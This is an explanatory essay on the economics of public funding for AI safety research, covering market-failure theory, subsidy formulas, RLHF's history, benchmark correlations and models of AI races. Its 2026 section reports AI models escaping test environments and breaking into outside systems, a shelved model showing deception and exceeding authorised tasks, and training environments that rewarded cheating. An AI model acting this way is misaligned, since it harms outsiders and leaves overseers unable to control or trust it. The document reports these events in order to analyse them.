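# Justifying public funding for AI safety research that also serves commercial aims

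## Why a government would pay for safety research

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through misbehaviour, failure or misuse. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Others work on interpretability, which explains a system's behaviour from its internal workings, or on robustness, which keeps a system behaving well when given strange or hostile inputs. Evaluation researchers measure what a system can do and how it tends to act. Much of the expertise is in universities, start-ups and the leading AI companies rather than in government laboratories, as Kraprayoon noted in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Governments also run a few bodies of their own, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security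 Institute.

Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety research. Unreliable products sell badly, and Kraprayoon observed that AI companies need security solutions before they can sell to regulated industries and large corporate customers. The same research can therefore protect third parties and help a company win contracts. A well-known example is training from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour.

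A government that pays for safety research that also serves commercial aims is providing mixed-aim funding, which is public funding meant to serve both a public interest, such as safety, and a commercial one, such as sales or growth. The government may pay for research that a company would have funded itself. But if it refuses to pay whenever a company stands to gain, it may leave undone much work that the public needs and that no company would finance alone.

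### The older argument about research in general

The usual starting point is a pair of papers by economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The first is Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company pays for research if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, whereas society should want the research if the total benefit exceeds the cost. The two rules agree only when the company can collect the full value of what it finds. Nelson thought this especially unlikely for basic research, because nobody can predict where its results will be useful. A company with a narrow range of products may well discover something that mainly helps another industry. Long delays before any sale and a dislike of risk reduce private spending further.

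In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a competitive market would not produce enough of it.

- Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure, because a researcher with such a policy would have little reason to succeed.
- The finder can't keep the benefits. Suppose tests show that some metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal in a furnace benefits from the tests, and so does the rival who goes on to examine related metals. No workable patent law could send a bill to all of them.
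- Information costs a lot to produce once and very little to pass on. The best price for using it, once it exists, is therefore about zero, and at that price nobody would pay to produce it.

Arrow also pointed out that a buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. These problems affect basic research most, since its output serves mainly as an input to other research. Arrow concluded that a government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance part of it.

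Research results have much in common with public goods. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) defines a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is costly to keep others from using. Missile defence is the textbook example. The benefits of research that reach people who didn't pay for it are called spillovers.

As the National Research Council stressed, the argument is that companies will do some basic research, but less than they would if they could capture all the benefits. The fact that AI companies employ safety researchers and publish their research therefore doesn't refute it. The papers that make this argument also don't prove that the shortfall is large in any particular field. Showing that it is large in AI safety requires facts about AI.

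### Four failures claimed for AI safety

A market failure occurs when private buying and selling yields less, or more, of something than would be best for society. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, is the most prominent recent statement that AI safety suffers from one. It says that market dynamics "may" push company incentives away from the level of risk reduction that society would want. The report recommends no policies, and its section on market failures concentrates on harm to outsiders, competition and unclear liability. Advocates of public funding usually claim two more failures, research spillovers and buyers who cannot judge safety, and other authors make the case for those.

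Because of **spillovers**, the Nelson and Arrow argument applies to AI almost unchanged. Jaffe (1996), in *Economic Analysis of Research Spillovers*, distinguished three ways research benefits people other than the company that pays for it. Rivals gain knowledge when they read a paper, take a product apart or hire the people who built it. Customers gain when competition forces an innovator to charge less than the improvement is worth to them. And some technologies are valuable only if many related ones succeed, so each company's project raises the value of the others. A published method for detecting deception in a language model would plainly benefit rivals in the first way.

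Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, conceded that a good part of AI safety research consists of small improvements to established techniques, which companies make on their own. He expected the shortage to be in exploratory work, where the initial cost is high and the results are easy to copy. He inferred this from the features of the research (it is intangible, it is young, and parts of it need real breakthroughs) and did not measure the gap. The inference is reasonable, but it supports paying for exploratory safety research, not for all research labelled "safety".

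AI systems can harm third parties, who neither made nor bought them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that enables someone to create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. The developer's incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when the damage is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

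The textbook remedy for pollution is to make the polluter pay, not to fund research, and courts could in principle make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can do this, since responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A company also can't pay damages beyond its assets, so it has too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. The case for public research money is therefore stronger for catastrophic harms than for ordinary ones.

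Buyers who cannot judge safety will not pay extra for it. If a hospital can't tell a carefully tested system from a carelessly tested one, the careful developer can't charge for the extra testing. Trout thought that consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well from public benchmarks and reviews, but that corporate buyers have a much harder time because their systems are complex and change quickly. He also noted that private sellers have begun to address this problem. AI vendors promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, and insurers sell policies against product failures. Where such a market is growing, he found public intervention harder to justify.

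AI assurance is the work of measuring, checking and reporting whether an AI system can be trusted. It depends on measurement methods that many parties accept, which the market may still lack. The National Research Council made the general point about technical standards, such as the thread sizes of nuts and bolts. A standard gains value as more people use it, so no single company may find it worthwhile to pay for designing one and then give it away.

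The remaining claim is that competition makes companies rush. A company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries. Trout argued that competition rewards the kinds of reliability that customers notice, but that protection against a rare catastrophe brings no dependable short-term advantage. He cited press reports of leading companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because an expert can want more safety research without believing that a market failure explains the shortage or that taxpayers should pay to fix it.

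Racing to release products also complicates the older argument that companies underinvest in research. The National Research Council acknowledged that companies sometimes spend too much on it, for instance when launching six months before a competitor is very profitable for the winner but of little benefit to anyone else. An AI race could easily lead companies to spend too much on capability and too little on safety. Public funding for safety research does not end the race, and a company that receives an excellent test for free still loses time by running it.

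Formal models at least partly support these informal arguments. In the one presented in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the provider of the underlying AI model may spend too little on safety because others get some of the benefit.

### The smallest payment that would work

Suppose a government accepts that some of these failures are real. It still needs to know how much to offer for a given project, and for that it has to look at the company's side of the ledger. The private return is what the company doing the research can expect to earn or save from it. The minimum subsidy is the smallest public payment that makes the project worth doing for the company:

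s = max(0, C − P)

Here C is the project's cost and P is its private return. If P is less than C, the state has to cover the difference. If P is greater than C, C − P is negative, and the "max" sets the subsidy at zero.

Take three invented projects that each cost 10 (in millions of pounds, say). The total social benefit counts everybody's gains, including the company's own.

| Project | Cost | Private return | Total social benefit | Minimum subsidy | Social benefit minus cost |
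|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 25 | 9 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 35 | 0 | 25 |

Project A might be a study of how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals, with almost no prospect of a product. Project B might be a testing tool that its maker can use but that rivals will soon copy. Project C could repair a customer-service chatbot that gives wrong answers, a visible failure of the kind Kraprayoon expected companies to fix because it hurts their income.

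Project C has the highest social benefit of the three but should get no public money. Jaffe made the same point about the Advanced Technology Program, an American scheme that shared the cost of companies' research. He warned that whatever raises a project's social return tends to raise its private return too, so a programme that picks the projects with the greatest social benefit will often pick those that companies would finance anyway. He advised looking for a wide gap between social and private returns. For the three invented projects, that gap is 24, 23 and 23, so it doesn't separate B from C by itself, but comparing each project's private return with its cost does.

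Project B is the typical case of research with both safety and commercial aims. Because the company also gains, the public needs to pay only 3 of the project's cost of 10. A rule against funding anything with a commercial use would save the public that 3 but lose a net benefit of 20.

The formula's weak point is P, the private return, because the state can't observe it. The company knows its prospects better and has a reason to understate them. If project B's developer convinces an official that its private return is only 4, the subsidy doubles to 6. If project C's developer claims 8 instead of 12, it collects 2 for work it had enough reason to do without a subsidy.

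### A test for funding

The minimum subsidy says what to pay, if the state pays. Whether it should pay depends on a further comparison:

a(S − C) > λs

On the left, S is the total social benefit and C is the cost, so S − C is the net gain to society if the project goes ahead. The symbol a is the probability that the project would not happen without the public money, a measure known as additionality. On the right, s is the subsidy paid, and λ (lambda) is the cost to the economy of raising one unit of tax, beyond the unit itself. This extra cost arises because taxes discourage some work and trade, and collecting them takes money.

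The subsidy is multiplied by λ because the payment itself is a transfer from taxpayers to the company, and only the cost of raising the money is a loss to the country as a whole. This test is lenient, and a government would want a stricter one if it cares who ends up with the money or if the subsidy goes to foreign shareholders.

For project A at its minimum subsidy, the test becomes 15a > 9λ, so a must exceed 0.6λ. For project B it becomes 20a > 3λ, so a must exceed only 0.15λ. If λ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, project A passes if there is more than an 18% chance that it would not otherwise happen, and project B passes if that chance is above 4.5%. Both thresholds are low, and project A very probably meets its threshold because no company would spend 10 to earn 1, though a charity or a university might have paid instead. The company will go ahead with project C regardless,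 so a is about zero and any subsidy fails the test.

In practice, public money may make a project start sooner or grow larger even though it would have happened anyway. Jaffe counted research that companies would do later, more slowly or on a smaller scale as part of the shortfall. In such cases, only the improvement belongs on the left-hand side.

Some safety results have a capability spillover, meaning that part of the result makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. If the spillover adds to the danger, that harm must also be subtracted from S.

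### Why a market failure is not enough

The test shows why some market failure is necessary. If a project's developer captures every benefit, P equals S. When the benefit exceeds the cost, the developer does the work unaided. When the developer needs a subsidy, the cost exceeds the private return and therefore the social benefit, so S − C is negative and the project fails the test whatever the values of a and λ.

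A market failure is not enough to justify public funding, partly because the state may choose badly. After making the case for public finance, Arrow acknowledged that nobody knows how much to spend and that paying researchers according to their costs gives them little incentive to be efficient. He also reported the view of his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments avoid risky invention and centralise too much, which is a problem if risky research is what the market neglects. Williamson, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Industrial Policy*, doubted that American programmes for joint research between companies were good at finding the ventures with the largest spillovers. He held that the programmes' real motive, at least initially, was fear of declining American competitiveness, and that spillovers were supplied as the justification later. Public funding for AI safety research with commercial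 aims could easily follow the same pattern, with safety used to justify a programme meant to improve competitiveness.

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, argues that governments should stop funding science because industry and philanthropy would do it better. According to *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a hostile account of his position in Issues in Science and Technology, he claims that public funding rests on a false "linear model" in which basic science comes first and technology follows from it. But the underinvestment argument requires only that the company paying for research fails to collect much of its value, which can happen whether science or technology comes first.

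Public money may also crowd out private spending by paying for work that a company would have funded anyway. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, has made this charge against government support for technology. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) argues instead that federal research support does not displace private research. ITIF is an advocacy body that wants more federal research spending. Neither general claim settles whether a particular grant displaces private spending. Crowding out is likely for project C and unlikely for project A, so a programme's record depends on which kind of project it attracts.

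Other remedies may be cheaper than funding research. Clearer liability could deal with some harm to third parties, and a common testing requirement could keep a careful company from losing ground to a careless one. Trout proposed compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. An insurer that covered all the major developers would gain from safety research because it would pay out less, whichever developer the research helped. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund his research. He accepted that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products, and he called public grants essential for that work. On his account, insurance would replace some grants but leave the case for project A largely unchanged.

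The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has used net public value as the criterion for government funding, separate from how basic or abstract the research is. That seems right for AI safety. The criterion can include applied work like project B and exclude a very abstract project.

### Missions instead of repairs

Some economists think it is a mistake to treat the market as the normal case and bring in the state wherever the market falls short. Nelson himself came to share this view. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that explaining public research at universities as a response to market failure is simplistic, because universities, public laboratories and scientific communities are part of how technology advances from the beginning. He had also dropped his earlier belief that basic researchers take little interest in practical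 uses. He argued that most modern science belongs to fields that seek both understanding and solutions to practical problems, such as cancer research and computer science. AI safety research fits that description well. If he is right, commercial applications are an ordinary feature of good research in such fields and do not show that the state is funding work it should leave to the market.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has built the best-known policy programme on a similar criticism. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that American public agencies took early risks behind the internet, satellite navigation and other technologies that companies later sold at great profit. In her later work she urges governments to choose missions, which are ambitious public goals with a direction and a deadline, usually modelled on the Moon landing. The state then organises research, purchasing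 and regulation around the goal, shaping markets and sometimes creating them rather than repairing them as the older theory recommends.

In AI safety, a market-failure funder starts from a proposal and asks what the company would have done anyway, while a mission funder would start from an outcome, such as reliable methods for checking an AI system before it runs part of a power grid, and assemble the projects needed to reach it. Project C might then receive support because the other projects depend on it, or because the state wants a say in how it turns out. The funder would judge the portfolio as a whole, so individual failures would count for less. Mazzucato also wants the public to share in the profits when its investments succeed, for example through equity stakes or conditions on prices and reinvestment. The Belfer Center cautions, however, that leaving ownership with whoever does the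 research is sometimes the best way to get the results made and used.

The mission view better addresses where projects come from, whereas the arithmetic takes the list as given. No company will submit a proposal for a field that does not yet exist. But the mission view sets no natural limit on what the government pays. "Make the country a leader in trustworthy AI" can pass for a mission, and a government pursuing it could pay in full for projects A, B and C without ever learning that C would have gone ahead anyway.

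## Safety work that companies pay for themselves

Some real safety research resembles Project C, the hypothetical project that a company would fund without help. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People worried about misaligned AI brought it to modern systems in 2017, and it later helped turn chatbots into commercial products, though nobody could have been sure at the outset that it would pay for itself.

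### How people's choices became a training method

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a score for cleaning a table properly, and a system trained on a crude one may raise its score without doing what people wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, cited this gap between human values and a system's objectives as a reason for their work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They proposed to learn the score from people's choices by repeating three steps.

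1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning a number to each moment of a clip.
3. The system practises behaviour that earns a high predicted reward, which yields new clips for people to compare.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, the predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

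Pr(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two options have equal totals, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The reward model can then replace most of the human judgments, so people had to judge less than 1% of the system's activity. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

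*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

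The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Both models are long obsolete, but the comparison explains why companies took up the method, which came from safety research and improved answers for OpenAI's customers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

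The method also did little harm to the product's other abilities. At first the training made the model worse at some standard tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, and they warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

Customers gained more from InstructGPT than the public did. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it usually followed users' instructions even when doing so could hurt someone, and when asked for toxic text, it wrote far more of it than GPT-3 did. Third parties had no say in the rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were implicitly training the model towards what customers valued, because most of their prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

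### The dispute over RLHF

Sceptics of public funding can point to RLHF as proof that markets supply useful safety research without subsidies. Companies adopted it because customers liked the results, and a government that subsidised it today would probably get nothing extra for its money.

The early years fit this account less well. In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit financed by donors. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalled that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A government using the minimum-subsidy formula at the time would reasonably have put the project nearer to A than to C. Donors were already paying for it, so a grant might have added little.

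Other critics think the research did harm because it succeeded commercially. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the most detailed case in the comments under Christiano's post. He estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, did as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he thought had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He doubted that others would have done the same work anyway, because the only other capability-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

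Christiano thought RLHF deserved much less of the credit. ChatGPT was a free, convenient chat service, and it reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed training on good sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. He also argued that if the method had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change.

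The two came closer once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2–5%. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the launch. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building very powerful systems. Both estimates cover the whole launch, and RLHF was only one part of it. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

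Much depends on how good the next-best technique was. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one with RLHF and one without, that suggested real but modest gains. Another participant pointed out that the models might also have differed in their training data. Habryka instead cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which he believed was trained without RLHF and which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". That would be good evidence for his side, but it rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the system.

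One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something sooner has effects even if somebody else would have done it later, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Two of the benefits he cited were that researchers could now study how RLHF fails, and that more ambitious methods of supervising AI use the same technical ingredients.

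His answer is also right for a public funder, though it doesn't weigh the social benefit against the speed-up. The estimates range from days to months, and they are participants' guesses about what would otherwise have happened. But neither man denied that RLHF makes AI systems more useful to customers, so companies have their own reasons to refine it, and any dangerous speed-up counts against its social benefit. Christiano objected to treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. He favoured work on failures that ordinary feedback misses, such as wrong answers that human judges can't detect, and cases where a model appears to contain information that its answers leave out. The case for public funding is stronger for that work than for refining RLHF.

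### Benchmarks that rise by themselves

A funder who wants to avoid paying for ordinary product improvement needs a way to recognise it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for one in the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to compare their models. The title refers to passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, which means that a model good at one test tended to be good at the rest. They used each model's value on this combination as its capability score.

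They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In these results, a higher safety benchmark score always means a safer model.

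| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
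| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Companies that build stronger models will tend to raise scores on the benchmarks at the top of the table whether or not anyone funds safety research. An official should therefore be suspicious of a proposal that promises only a better TruthfulQA score. Sycophancy is a more promising target, because the stronger models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues found almost the same pattern in models without chat training, so RLHF can't be the whole explanation.

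They also showed that intuition is unreliable. Two common measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, gave very different results. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only a 20.1% correlation.

The correlations are still weak evidence about any single project. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, which had the same architecture. Better training produced that gain, even though TruthfulQA scores mostly follow capability across different models. Ren and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on one model. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if a benchmark measured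 something other than capability. The correlations also come from models dating from 2024 or earlier, so a funder would have to recalculate them with current models.

A company may profit from a safety fix that is unrelated to general capability, for example if a biased system would expose its customers to lawsuits. A low correlation between safety and capability addresses the worry that scale alone will solve the problem, but the official still has to ask who would pay for the solution.

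### What companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested how much companies will give up for safety when their own systems misbehave. In July, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment.

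OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes "great cost and delays" to research but gives no monetary figure. The company also expanded its automatic monitoring of working models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That is a large overhead, but it applies to only part of what OpenAI runs. The Hugging Face break-in was not the only motive for these measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the safeguards weren't a direct reaction to it. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, then unreleased,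 might be dangerously good at hacking.

In late September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond the authorised task. The company gave up or postponed sales, which counts against the view that competition always overrides safety. But a customer who hands over a long task also wants an assistant that stays within its instructions and reports truthfully what it did, so the decision protected the product as well as the public.

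Anthropic made its largest shift of staff in early April, before it knew of its incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. It said that its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. In the same period, the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

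This effort covered model weights (the files that contain a trained model), customer data and the company's infrastructure. Anthropic conceded that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The damage disclosed in July fell on outsiders. A letter from the office of U.S. Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

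The theory of third-party harm would predict this pattern, but a single oversight can't prove that incentives caused it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another case that also fits the theory, an eleven-month gap in the company's use of filters against help with biological weapons. If one of the unfiltered conversations had led to an attack, most of the victims would have had no dealings with Anthropic.

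More spending might not have prevented the July incidents either, since some of the necessary knowledge was missing. Anthropic said its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science". Hardening one company's servers does little to provide that knowledge to everyone else.

Some of the companies' work does benefit others. Anthropic gave its outside evaluators practices for safer testing. It also published an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its enclosure and attacked other systems to score well, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Companies therefore do some research that greatly benefits their rivals, at least while a scandal makes the subject urgent, so a funder shouldn't assume that all such work needs a grant.

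### Sorting safety work by private return

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides safety work into security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Like other companies' categories, these are not based on who benefits from the work. For a public funder, three groups based on who benefits are more useful.

- Customers notice some of the work. Reducing made-up facts is an example, because people stop paying for an assistant that they can't trust. The minimum subsidy is usually zero.
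- Other work protects the developer, such as securing model weights against theft. The company would bear much of the loss, so it should pay for most of the protection. It may still stop short of what the public needs, because thieves could use a stolen model against other people. Public money could then pay for research on that extra level of security.
- The benefit of the remaining work falls mainly on outsiders. Research on filters that keep a model from helping to make biological weapons belongs here, as do methods for detecting misalignment that any developer or regulator can use. Here the private return is most likely to fall below the cost.

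Many projects belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI's monitoring protects strangers from a break-in, the company from scandal, and customers from an agent that exceeds its orders. There are no published figures on how much each of them benefits. Projects in the third group don't automatically qualify for grants either, since a government could require developers to use such filters instead.

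Customers can also notice safety work and dislike it. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a balance between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from becoming lazy when it meets obstacles, in an interview reported by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Where users prefer the bolder model, a company gains less from work on restraint than one would expect from how visible that work is to customers. The same may be true of work to reduce flattery.

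Projects also move between groups over time. RLHF began as speculative research and became something customers pay for. Safeguards for outside evaluations probably looked like a minor expense before July 2026, but afterwards they protected developers from months of delay and questions from Congress. Clearer liability would move more work out of the last group.

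## Economic models of company safety spending and of public remedies

Four recent mathematical models describe how a company's gains from safety work depend on its customers, its rivals and the law. Their conclusions differ on whether competition and subsidies make AI safer, largely because they cover different dangers. One covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice, and the other three cover disasters that would harm everybody.

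### Companies that buy access to a model

Tsoy studied a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies. His example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot cuts an agency's costs but can embarrass the agency, for instance by giving a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The provider and the agencies can both reduce such accidents by paying for safety data, examples that train the model to behave better. The provider decides how much to buy and then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency then adds its own safety data and decides how much of its service to sell.

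An agency wants the total amount of safety data, N, that makes this sum smallest:

A·b / N^β + c·N

The first part is the profit the agency loses through accidents, and the second is the price of the data, at c per unit. The constant b is the accident cost per sale before any extra training, β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, and A is the profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one. The best choice is N = (β·A·b / c)^(1/(1+β)).

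Agencies and the industry as a whole want different amounts of safety spending because they would put different values on A. When accidents push up one agency's costs, some of its customers move to other agencies, whose profits rise, so the industry loses less than the agency does. Each agency therefore buys safety partly to win business from the others, which pushes spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

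An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Four agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), β and c equal 1, and each agency loses 30,000/N to accidents. In the model, each agency's rivals then gain 20,000/N, so the industry loses 10,000/N. Prices also rise, and including travellers' losses brings the total to 27,000/N. An agency minimises 30,000/N + N, which gives N = √30,000, or about 173. The same calculation gives the other levels. The second row repeats it for looser substitutes, with the units scaled so that the industry's best level is again 100.

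| Similarity of services | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare | Market outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 164 | 173 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 141 |

Market welfare here means profits plus travellers' gains as buyers. Safety spending is slightly above the level that maximises this welfare when competition is fierce, and slightly below it when competition is milder.

But adding agencies also lowers the profit of each one, so each has less at stake and aims lower. With eight close competitors instead of four, each would aim for about 138 instead of 173, which is still far above the 58 that would then be best for the industry.

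The provider is more likely to spend too little. Its data help every agency at once, but it recovers only the part of their gain that it captures in bargaining. The data also suit each agency's business less well than the agency's own data do. Suppose that a number of the provider's examples is worth only the square root of that number of an agency's own, so that 100 are worth 10, and that the provider captures half of the gain through subscription fees. It then buys a quarter of the amount of data that would be best for the industry.

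The agencies make up the difference themselves, so the chatbots are equally safe but the industry pays more for it. A modest subsidy to the provider then adds nothing to total safety, because the agencies cut their own data purchases to match, whereas a subsidy to the agencies does increase it. Subsidising the provider makes the chatbots safer only when the provider already supplies so much data that the agencies buy none. A public funder could easily miss this crowding out, since the provider's own safety budget would visibly grow.

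The model depends most on the assumption that accidents cost the agencies money. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of safety can fall, because safer chatbots lower costs and increase sales, and every sale carries some harm that training can't remove. The results therefore give reason to expect companies to pay for everyday reliability, but they offer little evidence about harm to people who never deal with the companies.

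### A race to be first

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that could ruin one another, unlike the travel agencies, which suffer only from their own accidents. The companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

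A much simplified version, which ignores timing, shows the reasoning. A company's expected payoff is

p(1 − d)V − D·L

where p is its chance of winning, d is the chance of disaster if it wins, V is the prize, D is the chance of disaster whoever wins, and L is the company's loss in a disaster. Moving resources to speed raises p but also raises d. Suppose that V and L both equal 1, that p is the company's share of everyone's spending on speed, and that d is half the fraction of its resources that the company puts into speed. If N identical companies each do the best they can given what the others do, the risk of disaster is (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

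With two companies, each then puts 40% of its resources into speed, the risk of disaster is 20%, and each company's expected payoff is 0.2. With three, the figures are 50%, 25% and zero. With four, they are about 55%, 27% and about −0.09. The fourth company expects to lose by racing but still doesn't quit, because the other three would carry on with a 25% risk of disaster, and its payoff outside the race would be −0.25.

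In the full model too, more companies make the race faster and more dangerous, and above a critical number they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing and calls such conditions the "suicide region". According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing heavily in AI.

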